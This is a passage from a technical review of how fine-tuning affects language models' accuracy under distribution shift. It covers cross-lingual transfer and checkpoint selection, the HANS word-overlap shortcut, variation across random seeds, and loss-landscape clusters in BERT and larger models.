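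It isn't clear that the loss does harm either. On new topics, fine-tuned BART lost more than twice as much linguistic information as BERT and still scored 5 points higher on stance. Classifying an argument's stance may not require information about parts of speech. A linear classifier can also miss information that the model still has in a less accessible form.

Fine-tuning may also change how much a model relies on words that belong to one topic, such as "uranium" or "marijuana". Waldis and colleagues removed from the vectors any information a linear classifier could use to tell how topic-specific a word was, then repeated the three linguistic tests. Before fine-tuning, this lowered RoBERTa's scores more than those of any of the other four models. After fine-tuning on familiar topics, it lowered them by at most 3 points. RoBERTa's part-of-speech score had already fallen by almost 49 points,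 however, and had much less room to fall further, so the smaller loss doesn't necessarily show greater robustness.

### New languages, tested throughout the run

In *Don't Use English Dev* (2020), Keung, Lu and colleagues fine-tuned multilingual BERT on English and tested it in other languages throughout training. ("Dev" is short for development data, another name for validation data.) The tasks were MLDoc, which involves sorting news documents by subject and has 10,000 English training examples, and XNLI, which has 393,000. They saved a checkpoint after every 2% of the training data, which is about every 6 steps on MLDoc and every 245 on XNLI.

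In the plotted MLDoc run, English accuracy rose and levelled off, but Spanish and Japanese accuracy kept swinging by several points. As English accuracy improved, Spanish accuracy tended to improve too, while Japanese accuracy tended to get worse. Turkish accuracy on XNLI also declined somewhat as training continued.

Keung and colleagues picked random pairs of checkpoints whose accuracy in the target language differed by at least half a point, then counted how often English validation accuracy had changed in the same direction. Chance agreement would be 50%. On MLDoc, agreement ranged from 42% for Japanese to 59% for Spanish, while validation accuracy in the target language changed in the same direction at least 90% of the time. On XNLI, agreement between English and the target language was 88% for French and 76% for Spanish, but below 50% for Hindi, Swahili, Vietnamese and Turkish, with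 Turkish lowest at 35%.

Some of this is probably noise. When English accuracy has levelled off at around 97%, classifying one more document correctly in a validation set of 1,000 raises it by only 0.1 points, and changes that small will match the direction of anything else about half the time. English validation accuracy agreed with English test accuracy 90% of the time on XNLI, but that figure also counts only pairs in which test accuracy differed by half a point, and in English many of those pairs presumably include a checkpoint from before the plateau. Agreement of 35% is harder to explain as noise, since the two accuracies have to move in opposite directions more often than not. Even so, many pairs from the same run can all reflect a single slow decline.

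Accuracy also varied with the random seed. Keung and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning ten times and kept the checkpoint with the best English validation accuracy from each run. On MLDoc, English accuracy varied by less than a point, from 96.8% to 97.7%, while French varied from 63.4% to 78.4%. The other languages varied by 5 to 8 points. On XNLI the spread was smaller, from 1.6 points in Turkish to 4.3 in Thai. Turkish had the lowest directional agreement and the smallest spread, so English accuracy can predict the direction of change poorly without much loss of accuracy in the other language.

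It is unclear why MLDoc was so much less stable than XNLI, because the two differ in several ways. The XNLI test sets are professional translations of the English one, so only the language changes. MLDoc uses different documents in each language, so the content changes too. MLDoc also has about a fortieth of XNLI's training data, and Keung and colleagues used a learning rate ten times smaller for it.

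Published results show the same problem. Four papers reported MLDoc scores for multilingual BERT, all using the same pre-trained model and dataset. Their English accuracies were within a point of each other, but their Japanese accuracies ranged from 56.5% to 73.2%. A new method that beat an older one by several points on this benchmark might have done so only because its checkpoint happened to score well.

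### Forgetting, or too many equally good solutions

Keung and colleagues attribute the declines to forgetting, as training on English alone may overwrite some of what multilingual BERT learned about other languages in pre-training. This would explain why Japanese gets worse while English improves. It explains less well why ten runs that are equally good at English differ by 15 points in French.

Wu, Van Durme and Dredze (2022) offer a different explanation in *Zero-shot Cross-lingual Transfer is Under-specified Optimization*. Many settings of the weights do the task equally well in English, but only a few of those also do it well in another language, such as Hindi. Training on English data provides no way to tell these settings apart, so which one a run reaches is partly luck.

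They tested this by mixing the weights of two models. Both started from the same initial weights, but one trained on English examples only and the other on English and target-language examples together. The mixture is

θ(α) = α · θ_both + (1 − α) · θ_English

where θ stands for all the weights of a model. With α = 0 the result is the English-only model, with α = 1 it is the bilingual one, and values in between give models that nobody trained. As α went from 0 to 1, English performance stayed about the same, while performance in the target language improved smoothly and almost linearly. The pattern held across four tasks and eight target languages, and also when the source language was Arabic instead of English.

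As expected, the bilingual model is better in the target language, because it trained on labelled examples in that language. But English performance hardly changed along the line between the two models. The English-only model can therefore move quite far towards or away from a good Hindi model with little change in its English score. However, a model does not follow this line during fine-tuning, so the experiment shows that such drift is possible but does not track it.

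Both explanations could be partly right. Forgetting predicts a decline over time, and under-specification predicts drift whose direction depends on the seed. Wu and colleagues cite earlier work in which preserving a model's multilingual word-prediction ability improved transfer but did not close the gap. They also found that small changes in the weights affected target-language performance less in XLM-R, a newer multilingual encoder, than in multilingual BERT. Transfer can erode even when training covers all the languages. *Analyzing the Mono- and Cross-Lingual Pretraining Dynamics of Multilingual Language Models* (2022) found that a replica of XLM-R transferred less well between languages at the end of pre-training than at its best point.

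### The cost of choosing in English

Keung and colleagues recommend that researchers publish an oracle score alongside the usual one. For the oracle score, the model still trains only on English, but the researcher picks the checkpoint using labelled validation data in the target language. This score estimates the best accuracy the run could have reached, and it prevents an unlucky choice of checkpoint from distorting a comparison between methods.

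Oracle selection sometimes improves accuracy very little. On XNLI, the best of ten runs reached 57.3% in Thai with oracle selection and 55.3% with English selection. In Bulgarian the figures were 70.0% and 69.7%, and in French both were 74.6%. Because these are only the best scores, they don't show how much oracle selection helps in a bad run.

Schmidt, Vulić and Glavaš (2023), in *Free Lunch*, report averages over five seeds instead. They fine-tuned XLM-R on English, usually for ten epochs, saved a checkpoint after each epoch and compared four ways of getting a final model. The fourth averages the weights of all the checkpoints from a run, which requires no validation data. Scores are accuracy for natural language inference and F1 for the other tasks, averaged over the target languages.

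| Task | Last checkpoint | Best on English | Best on target language (oracle) | Average of all checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference between sentences | 61.8 | 61.9 | 62.3 | 62.8 |
| Question answering | 54.2 | 54.8 | 56.5 | 54.9 |
| Named entities | 47.1 | 47.4 | 51.0 | 49.3 |
| Parts of speech | 68.1 | 68.1 | 68.8 | 68.0 |

Choosing a checkpoint by English validation data was hardly better than taking the last one. It scored 0.4 points below the oracle on inference and 3.6 below on named entities. The oracle has an extra advantage because it can pick a different checkpoint for each language, and the named-entity test covers dozens of languages. Averaging did better than English selection on inference and named entities, and about as well on the other two tasks. On inference, it also did better than the oracle.

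Schmidt and colleagues also varied the length of training. For inference, the last checkpoint scored 62.1 after half the usual number of steps, 61.8 after the usual number and 61.3 after double. For named entities, it scored 48.8, 47.1 and 47.0 at the same three lengths, while the oracle score rose from 50.4 to 51.0 and then 51.5, so the longer runs passed through better checkpoints than the ones they ended with. These are separate runs with different learning-rate schedules, so their scores don't form a single curve, but they suggest a slow decline late in training on these two tasks. Question answering and part-of-speech tagging showed no such trend.

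Averaging also has a weakness because it includes checkpoints from before the model has learned the task. On the question-answering set, which has only 3,696 English training examples, the average scored 52.7 with the shorter training schedule, below the last checkpoint's 54.4.

Schmidt and colleagues object to using oracle selection for headline results. A zero-shot score is one for a language with no labelled examples, so a score that depends on labelled target-language data doesn't qualify. They add that anyone who has such labels should train on them. In a separate named-entity experiment, training on 50 labelled examples per target language and choosing the checkpoint with target-language validation data gave an F1 of 77.3. Training on 100 examples and keeping the last checkpoint gave 78.9. These points count against using an oracle in practice, but they don't really conflict with the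 proposal from Keung and colleagues to report the oracle score alongside the ordinary one.

### Choosing without labels in the target language

Chen and Ritter (2021), in *Model Selection for Cross-Lingual Transfer*, trained a separate network to choose between models. They fine-tuned 240 copies of multilingual BERT on English with different seeds, learning rates and numbers of epochs, and set 60 aside for the final test. The F1 scores of those 60 models on Spanish named entity recognition ranged from about 70 to 78.

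The selector needs no labels in the target language. It runs unlabelled text in that language through a fine-tuned model, averages the vectors that come out, and combines the result with a vector describing the language's grammar and other features. From these it computes a score s. To train the selector, Chen and Ritter used other languages, called pivots, for which they had labelled validation data and so knew which models were better. The selector's estimate of the probability that model i beats model j is

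P(i beats j) = σ(s_i − s_j)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the selector so that better models get higher scores. For a new language, the developer takes the model with the highest score.

On Spanish named entities, English validation data picked a model with an F1 of 74.6, and the selector picked one with 75.7. Selecting with the full Spanish validation set also gave 75.7, so the top of the range seems hard to find even with labels. These are the average gains over English selection for each task:

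| Task | Learned selector | 100 labelled target sentences | All target validation data (oracle) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | +0.9 | +0.3 | +1.0 |
| Question answering | +1.1 | +0.8 | +1.2 |
| Relations between entities | +3.3 | −0.5 | +3.6 |
| Roles in events | +2.1 | +0.8 | +3.0 |
| Named entities | +1.1 | −1.1 | +2.1 |

So a small labelled sample in the target language can be a worse guide than English, at least for tasks where 100 sentences don't cover all the labels. For eight languages missing from multilingual BERT's pre-training, such as Quechua and Maori, the selector gained 4.7 points on named entities and the oracle gained 7.1.

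The method requires labelled data in the pivot languages and many fine-tuned models to learn from. When Chen and Ritter also fine-tuned the models on the pivot data, the selector's advantage on part-of-speech tagging shrank to 0.1 points. The 60 models came from finished runs with different settings, so the experiment doesn't show whether the selector could rank checkpoints from one run, which may be much more alike.

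In *Why Does Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Generation Fail?*, Li and Murray (2023) chose between checkpoints from the same run. They used mT5, a multilingual encoder-decoder model that writes its answers as text. At each training iteration, they gave the encoder 512 sentences and their translations, then measured the cosine similarity between the two sets of vectors it produced. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. As they fine-tuned mT5 on English, the similarity between English and the other languages rose, whether the task was tagging parts of speech, recognising paraphrases or writing summaries.

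Giving a sentence and its translation the same vector should help with classification. An English sentence and its French translation have the same label, so whatever the model learned in English applies to the French sentence too. For text generation, the right output differs between languages. If the vectors for a Chinese text and an English one are nearly identical, the decoder can't use them to determine which language to write in, and a model fine-tuned on English tends to write English. In an example from Li and Murray, mT5 summarizes Chinese health advice sensibly, but in English.

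The correlations between similarity and performance in the target languages fit this account, though much better for classification than for generation. For the classification tasks, they were 0.89 for part-of-speech tagging and 0.91 for paraphrase identification. For three generation tasks, they were between −0.33 and −0.39.

For generation, Li and Murray therefore chose the checkpoint whose vectors for English and the target language were least similar. This requires translated sentences but no labelled examples of the task. They compared it with English and oracle selection on summarisation and story completion, using ROUGE-L, which scores a text's overlap with a reference text from 0 to 100. The averages below cover Spanish, German, French and Chinese.

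| Task | Best on English | Lowest similarity | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising | 22.0 | 24.4 | 25.3 |
| Story completion | 26.5 | 30.8 | 31.4 |

On summarising, English selection scored 3.2 points below the oracle and the similarity rule 0.9 below. On story completion, the gaps were 4.9 and 0.6 points. The similarity rule's average gain over English selection is therefore 3.3 points, less than the 4.1 given in the paper's introduction. Its largest gains were 4.1 points for Chinese summaries and 6.7 for French stories.

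Similarity tends to rise throughout fine-tuning, so the rule may amount to picking an early checkpoint. Taken literally, it could select a model that has barely started to learn the task. Li and Murray did not compare the rule with always stopping at a fixed early point, so we can't tell how much measuring similarity helps. The rule would presumably pick bad checkpoints for classification, where higher similarity went with better transfer.

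Replacing part of the English data with examples in a second language, while keeping the total the same, limited the rise in similarity during training, and the model wrote in the wrong language less often. Mixing Chinese into the English data improved summaries in 13 of the 15 other languages.

### Cross-lingual work in 2025 and 2026

Some newer results complicate the link between similarity and transfer. *Middle-Layer Representation Alignment for Cross-Lingual Transfer in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2025) found that fine-tuning large language models on a task barely changed how similarly they represented different languages. If similarity hardly changes during fine-tuning, it can't be much use for ranking checkpoints. *Why Better Cross-Lingual Alignment Fails for Better Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) studied encoders that were first trained to represent translations more similarly and then fine-tuned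 on a task as usual. The greater similarity did not reliably improve their performance in other languages, which casts doubt on the idea that similarity makes classification transfer.

Fine-tuning an encoder on one language may still lower its score in another. *When Semantic Overlap Is Not Enough* (2026) used XLM-R to detect euphemisms. Fine-tuning on English raised the English F1 from 0.71 to 0.85, but the fine-tuned model scored 0.68 in Turkish, compared with 0.72 for a frozen baseline. The gap between the languages grew from about zero to 17 points. This looks like the opposite of the result for new topics, where all five models improved on their frozen scores. But the lower Turkish score is evidence that fine-tuning did harm only if the frozen model's classifier was also trained on English alone. If it was trained on Turkish labels, that could explain its higher Turkish score.

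A larger model did not close the gap in *Improving Cross-Lingual Transfer for Sequential Sentence Classification in Research Papers* (2026), which compared Qwen2.5-3B, a generative model with about 3 billion parameters, with a classifier built on multilingual BERT. Qwen averaged an F1 of 0.611 when the training and test languages were the same and 0.525 when they differed. The BERT classifier averaged 0.488 and 0.394, so its gap was about the same size. Qwen's score also depended on which language it was trained on. It scored 0.642 when trained on Japanese and tested on Chinese, but 0.451 when the languages were swapped.

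Many researchers still choose checkpoints using source-language data. *Beyond Clean Accuracy* (2026) selects its checkpoints on English validation data and then tests them in other languages, and *Zero-Shot to Full-Resource* (2026) uses held-out source-language data to set the number of epochs. This prevents target-language labels from influencing the choice, but differences of a few points between methods may still be due to which checkpoint was chosen.

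Other recent work studies generative models and reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers instead of training it to copy given ones. *Beyond English-Centric Training* (2025) found that reinforcement learning carried over to other languages better than supervised fine-tuning did. *GRPO Beyond English* (2026) found that much of the improvement from training in one language transfers to others, but less transfers to languages with little pre-training data, such as Swahili and Telugu. In *A Post-trainer's Guide to Multilingual Training Data*, Shimabucoro, Üstün and colleagues (2025) studied models with up to 35 billion parameters and found that how well abilities transferred depended on the combination of training settings rather than on any single factor.

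*When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) follows models step by step during training, but it trains them in the target language, so it doesn't measure the gap between in-distribution and shifted accuracy. One run trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on school arithmetic problems in Ukrainian. Between about steps 100 and 250, the model's written reasoning switched from Ukrainian to English and its accuracy jumped. By the end, accuracy had risen by 17 points to 70.9%, and only 0.3% of the words in its reasoning were Ukrainian. An extra reward for staying in Ukrainian almost completely prevented the switch, but accuracy improved less.

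## Shortcuts, random seeds and the choice of shifted test set

Ten runs of multilingual BERT that were equally good in English differed by up to 15 points in French. Runs tested only in English can differ even more when the shifted test targets a shortcut. In one experiment, 100 copies of BERT scored within about a point of each other on MNLI but anywhere from 0% to 66% on one simple type of sentence pair. Accuracy on such pairs can also keep rising for several epochs after MNLI accuracy has levelled off.

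### The word-overlap shortcut

A shortcut is a rule that gives the right answer for most of the training data but does not hold in general. The best-known one in MNLI is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. A model using this shortcut would wrongly predict that "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies "the lawyer visited the doctor".

The HANS challenge set covers three versions of this shortcut. The loosest ignores word order, as in the doctor and lawyer example. A stricter version applies to any unbroken run of words from the first sentence, so that "the doctor near the actor danced" seems to imply "the actor danced". The strictest applies only to complete grammatical units, such as "the artist slept" in "if the artist slept, the actor ran". McCoy and colleagues wrote 30 templates and generated 1,000 pairs from each. The implication holds in half of the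 templates.

People find some of these pairs hard. Crowd workers averaged 76% accuracy and three linguists averaged 97%. But the crowd workers were about equally accurate whether the right answer was yes or no, while the models almost always answered yes.

McCoy and colleagues counted 261 counterexamples to the word-overlap shortcut in MNLI. In 133 of them, the first sentence contains a negation that the second lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could learn a separate rule about negation and keep the shortcut for everything else. When the team added 30,000 HANS-like pairs, about 8% of MNLI's size, to the training data, BERT did very well on HANS and no worse on MNLI. So BERT can learn these distinctions, but MNLI provides little training signal for them.

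### Rare counterexamples take longer to learn

In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) tested how much models depend on these rare counterexamples. They counted 727 MNLI training pairs in which the second sentence uses only words from the first but does not follow from it. They then removed more and more of the pairs whose second sentence does not follow from the first, starting with those with the highest word overlap, and HANS accuracy fell. With 6.4% of the training data removed, most pre-trained models were close to 50%, as bad as models without pre-training. Removing the same number of random pairs did not have this effect.

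At that point the team had removed about 25,000 pairs, far more than 727, so pairs with partial overlap must help too. The result suggests that pre-training makes a model better at learning from a few counterexamples but doesn't protect it from the shortcut by itself, because the advantage mostly disappears when the counterexamples are gone.

Tu and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT for 20 epochs, testing it after each. Accuracy on MNLI and on the paraphrase dataset QQP levelled off at around epoch 3. Accuracy on their challenge sets, HANS for MNLI and PAWS for QQP, kept rising until around epoch 10. An epoch of MNLI is about 12,000 steps, so HANS accuracy kept rising for some 85,000 steps after MNLI accuracy had levelled off.

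The model was similarly slow to learn the counterexamples within MNLI. For pairs with at least 80% word overlap and no implication, the training loss took more than 15 epochs to get close to zero. Accuracy on held-out pairs of this kind levelled off at around epoch 10, compared with epoch 5 for the whole validation set. These pairs have little effect on overall accuracy because there are so few of them. The 727 pairs with complete overlap are less than 0.2% of the training data, so in a validation set with the same mix, going from 0% to 100% accuracy on them would raise overall accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points.

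A developer who stopped when MNLI accuracy levelled off would therefore miss much of the improvement on HANS. Stopping when the validation loss starts to rise could be just as bad, since that loss increased during the later epochs while accuracy stayed about the same. The shift gap narrowed late in training here because shifted accuracy rose. Turkish accuracy on XNLI, by contrast, declined somewhat during similar training on English.

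The number of points gained from the extra epochs is harder to estimate. Tu and colleagues compare their BERT's 62.5% on HANS with 53.8% for the model in the original HANS study, which had trained for less time. But *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples* (Yaghoobzadeh, Mehri and colleagues, 2019) reports 62.9% for the same size of BERT after only three epochs. Differences in software, settings or luck can evidently matter as much as several epochs of training. The learning curves are better evidence because they track the same runs as training continues.

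PAWS also shows that some counterexamples are much harder to learn from than others. Even with long training, BERT scored only 36% on it, while an identical network without pre-training scored 41%. Tu and colleagues also trained models directly on about 12,000 examples from each challenge set. The models quickly reached 100% on HANS, but on PAWS they improved slowly and had difficulty reaching 90%. PAWS sentences are on average more than twice as long as those in HANS, and their grammar is more complex. QQP also has only 247 counterexamples of the PAWS kind.

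Training BERT on several related datasets at once raised its PAWS score from 36% to 46%. Removing 228 counterexamples from QQP eliminated nearly all of that gain, even though the other datasets were still included. The extra data seems to have helped mainly by making BERT better at learning from those counterexamples.

### A second round on forgotten examples

Tu and colleagues could find the counterexamples because they already knew the shortcut. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues wanted a method that doesn't require this knowledge, so they recorded which training examples a model got right after each epoch. They call an example "forgettable" if the model gets it right and later gets it wrong, or never gets it right.

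They mostly used models much weaker than BERT for this step, on the theory that a weak model relies more on shortcuts and so fails on more of the examples that contradict them. One of these models averages the word vectors in each sentence and ignores their order. Over five epochs, 63,390 of the 392,703 MNLI training pairs were forgettable for this model, compared with 17,748 for BERT.

The forgettable pairs do contain more counterexamples. In MNLI as a whole, 31.5% of contradictions have a word such as "not" or "never" in the second sentence, compared with 10.4% of other pairs, so negation is a useful clue to contradiction. Among the word-averaging model's forgettable pairs, the figures are 9.9% and 11.5%, so there it is slightly misleading.

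Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on all of MNLI for three epochs, then for three more epochs at a lower learning rate on only the forgettable pairs.

| Second round of training | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.4 | 62.9 |
| 63,390 random pairs | 84.3 | 63.6 |
| Pairs forgettable for BERT | 83.0 | 68.9 |
| Pairs forgettable for the word-averaging model | 83.1 | 70.5 |

The random pairs made little difference, so the gain didn't come from the extra steps. On the paraphrase task, the same treatment raised PAWS accuracy from 34.5% to 48.8% and lowered QQP accuracy from 90.9% to 89.0%.

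The order of training matters, because rare examples seem to be useful once a model has learned the ordinary task but are a poor way to teach it. When BERT trained only on its own forgettable pairs, it scored 49.6% on MNLI and 37.9% on HANS. Training on the same number of random pairs gave 74.7% and 50.8%.

Some of the improvement on HANS may come from a change in how readily BERT predicts an implication. Before the second round, BERT's confidence already partly separated the pairs with an implication from those without one. But the best cut-off was very high, and with the usual cut-off of 50% BERT predicted an implication too often. After the second round, 50% was the best cut-off. A HANS score could therefore change a lot between checkpoints without much change in how well the model can distinguish the two kinds of pairs.

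The benefit was also specific to certain shortcuts. The second round did not improve accuracy on three other difficult inference tests. One of these is a subset of MNLI's test data designed to be hard for models that use only the second sentence. For that test, Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues used a weak model given only the second sentence to find forgettable pairs, and training on those pairs raised accuracy from 76.5% to 78.0%. So using the method requires some knowledge of the shortcut, at least to choose the weak model.

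### One hundred runs of BERT

The runs behind all these averages differ widely. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times, for three epochs each. The runs started from the same pre-trained weights and differed only in the starting weights of the classification head and the order of the training examples.

On MNLI, the 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. Any two of them gave the same label to 93% of the validation examples on average, and all 100 were right on two thirds of the examples. On HANS, they were almost always right when the implication held. The largest differences were on pairs that use the same words in a different order and have no implication:

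| Type of pair | Lowest | Highest | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 19% | 17 |
| With a prepositional phrase | 4% | 76% | 41% | 18 |
| With a relative clause | 9% | 67% | 33% | 14 |
| With two nouns joined by "and" | 12% | 72% | 45% | 15 |
| Passive | 0% | 4% | 1% | 1 |

The swapped pairs, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer", require only a basic grasp of who did what to whom. One model got two thirds of them right and another got none, and a developer could not have told which was which from their MNLI scores. The total HANS score also reflects little of this variation, because these five types make up one sixth of the test. A 50-point difference on them changes the total by only about 8 points.

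The spread is far too wide to be sampling error, which would be just over 1 point at 19% accuracy with 1,000 independent pairs of each type. But pairs from one template are very similar, so a model tends to get many of them right or wrong together. In *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets* (2020), Zhou, Nie and colleagues give this as one reason scores on challenge sets are unstable. Testing a model on a thousand pairs built from one template may therefore be little more informative than testing it on a handful.

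None of these runs failed, since all 100 models learned MNLI. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020), in *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT*, distinguish failed runs from variation among successful ones. In failed runs, the training signal nearly vanishes before it reaches the lower layers, and the model never learns the task. Correcting the early learning rate, or training longer at a lower rate, largely prevents this. Successful runs with almost the same training loss still differ in validation accuracy. The HANS results look like an extreme case of this variation, so a recipe that prevents failed runs may do little to reduce it.

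McCoy, Min and Linzen suspected that the models would have differed even more if each had also been pre-trained separately. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, tested something similar on a small artificial task. They pre-trained 278 small networks on statements about the positions of cities, changing only the seed, and fine-tuned each one to calculate angles between lines connecting cities. Each fine-tuning question used cities only from the Americas or only from the rest of the world. Questions in the shifted test combined cities from both groups.

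All the networks had nearly the same loss at the end of pre-training, but their best accuracy on the shifted test ranged from 7% to 50%. In-distribution accuracy was a poor predictor of shifted accuracy. Its median was 89%, and networks that never generalised scored as well as those that did. Yang and Park also fine-tuned seven of the networks 14 times each and found that the fine-tuning seed mattered much less than the pre-training seed, except for networks on the borderline between generalising and failing. BERT's behaviour on HANS would fit this pattern if its pre-trained weights are borderline for these sentence types, but that is a guess.

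There is much less evidence for large models. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) notes that comparisons across several seeds are rare because fine-tuning is expensive. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) measures how often models comply with harmful requests, using five runs for each combination of model and dataset. In the most variable case, a Llama model with about a billion parameters scored between 0.73 and 0.82 depending on the seed. Fine-tuning made every model more harmful, so the seed affected only the size of the increase.

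### Can longer training rescue a run that learned the shortcut?

In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) give a reason to doubt that the worst of the 100 runs only needed more time, even if HANS accuracy rises until epoch 10. They studied the same 100 models using the loss landscape, in which every possible setting of the weights is a location and the loss there is its height. Training moves the model downhill, and two models can end up in the same valley or in different valleys with a ridge between them.

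To look for ridges, Juneja and colleagues mixed the weights of two models in different proportions and measured the MNLI validation loss of each mixture. The height of the barrier between models A and B is

barrier = max over α of [ L(α·θ_A + (1 − α)·θ_B) − (α·L(θ_A) + (1 − α)·L(θ_B)) ]

where θ stands for a model's weights, L for the loss, and α for a proportion between 0 and 1. If both models have a loss of 0.4 and the worst mixture has 0.6, the barrier is 0.2. Their final measure is the highest barrier on any stretch of the line between the two models, which also picks up a bump that is lower than one of the endpoints.

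There was little or no barrier between the five models with the best scores on the word-order pairs, or between the five with the worst. There was usually a clear barrier between a good model and a bad one. Across all 100 models, Juneja and colleagues found two clusters. The 12 models in the smaller cluster averaged 10% on the word-order pairs and seem to treat a sentence as an unordered set of words. The models in the larger cluster, which Juneja and colleagues call "generalising", averaged 30%, though random guessing would score 50%. These models are more sensitive to grammar and tend to rely on the version of the shortcut that involves complete grammatical units.

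To find out whether models move between clusters, the team fine-tuned another 100 BERT models on QQP and compared them at three points in training. Shortcut models near the edge of their cluster drifted towards the generalising one. Models near the centre of either cluster became more settled in it. So more training might help a borderline run, but a run deep in the shortcut cluster will probably stay there.

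The evidence for this conclusion is fairly thin. The QQP models trained for only three epochs, whereas Tu and colleagues saw improvement over ten. The two QQP clusters also differ by just 1.2 points of F1 on PAWS, so moving from one to the other would hardly change the score. Training may also be able to get around a barrier on the straight line between two models, since Juneja and colleagues easily found curved paths between the two MNLI clusters along which the loss stayed nearly constant.

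The findings are compatible with the rising curves from Tu and colleagues, which average over five seeds. An average can rise even if one run does not improve, and a model can improve without leaving its cluster. If 12% of runs end up in the shortcut cluster, there is about an even chance that a set of five runs includes none of them.

The two-cluster pattern may also be specific to BERT. RoBERTa, which has the same architecture but more pre-training, scored better on the word-order pairs and showed no clear clusters. On CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatical, only one of 48 BERT models was separated from the rest, and that model performed best on shifted data.

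### Different test sets, different curves

Large generative models can be just as erratic. In *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned OPT models with 125 million to 30 billion parameters for 40 epochs on very small samples of MNLI or RTE, and tested them on the word-overlap part of HANS. They ran each setting with ten different samples and compared three ways of choosing a checkpoint.

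With 16 training examples, selecting checkpoints by in-distribution accuracy gave good HANS scores only for the largest models. Oracle selection, which uses HANS accuracy itself, also gave good scores for some smaller models, so their training runs had evidently produced good checkpoints that were missed when selecting by in-distribution accuracy. The last checkpoint often did well on HANS after training on RTE but usually did badly after training on MNLI, although both are inference tasks.

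Boglioni and colleagues extended this design to seven shifted tests. The December 2025 version of their study covers four OPT models with 2.7 to 30 billion parameters and three OLMo2 models with 7 to 32 billion. They fine-tuned each model on 32, 64 or 128 examples from MNLI or SNLI, with three runs per setting. They used LoRA, which trains only a small number of added weights. They removed all neutral examples, so the answer is always yes or no and random guessing gets 50%.

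These are the scores of the two largest models after training on 128 MNLI examples, at the checkpoint with the best MNLI accuracy:

| Test set | What it contains | OPT 30B | OLMo2 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (in-distribution) | Many genres of speech and writing | 89.0 | 87.4 |
| SNLI | Sentences based on image captions | 86.8 | 81.8 |
| SciTail | Science exam questions | 74.7 | 53.7 |
| RTE | General inference | 71.2 | 69.2 |
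| HANS | Word-overlap shortcuts | 59.3 | 61.5 |
| ANLI | Pairs that people wrote to fool models | 53.0 | 68.3 |
| WNLI | What a pronoun refers to | 50.7 | 68.2 |
| PAWS | Sentences with rearranged words | 48.6 | 66.9 |

For OPT 30B, the shift gap is 2 points on SNLI and 40 on PAWS. OPT is better on three of the shifted sets and OLMo2 on four, so a researcher could call either model more robust depending on which test set they chose. The averages are also rough, since OLMo2's SNLI score varied by about 25 points across the three runs.

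OPT's shifted accuracy also swung up and down during training, mostly unpredictably, while OLMo2's was fairly steady. A single checkpoint is therefore a much less reliable sample of an OPT run than of an OLMo2 run.

### Partial correlation, with an example

Boglioni and colleagues compared shifted tests with each other by correlating the residuals (actual minus expected accuracy) instead of the raw scores. A model gets better at most things during fine-tuning, so the raw scores on two tests could rise together just because the model is learning the task. Correlating the residuals, called partial correlation, removes this shared trend.

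A hypothetical example has four checkpoints and two shifted tests, A and B. A straight line fitted to each test's scores gives the expected accuracy on that test at each level of in-distribution accuracy.

| ID accuracy | Test A | Expected | Residual | Test B | Expected | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 57 | 55 | +2 | 51 | 52 | −1 |
| 70 | 58 | 60 | −2 | 57 | 58 | −1 |
| 80 | 63 | 65 | −2 | 69 | 64 | +5 |
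| 90 | 72 | 70 | +2 | 67 | 70 | −3 |

The raw scores on A and B have a correlation of +0.77, but the residuals, which account for how well the model has learned the task, have a correlation of −0.67. This means that checkpoints that do better than expected on one test tend to do worse than expected on the other. The third checkpoint is the best for B, and the fourth is the best for A.

Boglioni and colleagues did this for every pair of shifted tests. They mainly used flexible curves, but straight lines gave similar results. They found no general pattern. The same pair of tests could have a strong positive correlation in one model and a negative one in another. The correlations did not get consistently stronger in larger models, and training on SNLI instead of MNLI made no systematic difference.

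Individual correlations may be unreliable for several reasons. Neighbouring checkpoints have similar weights, so a run contains far fewer independent observations than checkpoints. The calculation also pools three runs. If one run were better on SNLI and worse on PAWS throughout, that alone could produce a strong negative correlation, even if the two scores rose and fell together within each run. And when a model stays close to 50% on a test, as OPT does on WNLI, its residuals may be mostly noise. Some of the sign changes could come from these problems, and finding out which would take many more than three runs.

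### What one curve can support

If HANS accuracy keeps rising after MNLI accuracy has levelled off in even one run, then a plateau in in-distribution accuracy doesn't guarantee a plateau in shifted accuracy. A single run can't show how often this happens, or whether the cause is the model, the training recipe or the seed.

Comparing two fine-tuning recipes takes many runs. On the swapped pairs, the standard deviation between BERT runs was 17 points, so the difference between two single runs of the same recipe has a standard deviation of about 24. With five runs of each recipe, the averages would still have to differ by about 21 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Most of the improvements in this literature are smaller, although many are on total HANS scores, which vary less.

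Fine-tuning with a hundred random seeds would measure accuracy on HANS precisely, but accuracy on PAWS could still change in the opposite direction. A claim about shifted accuracy in general requires testing on several kinds of shift, with a separate curve for each.

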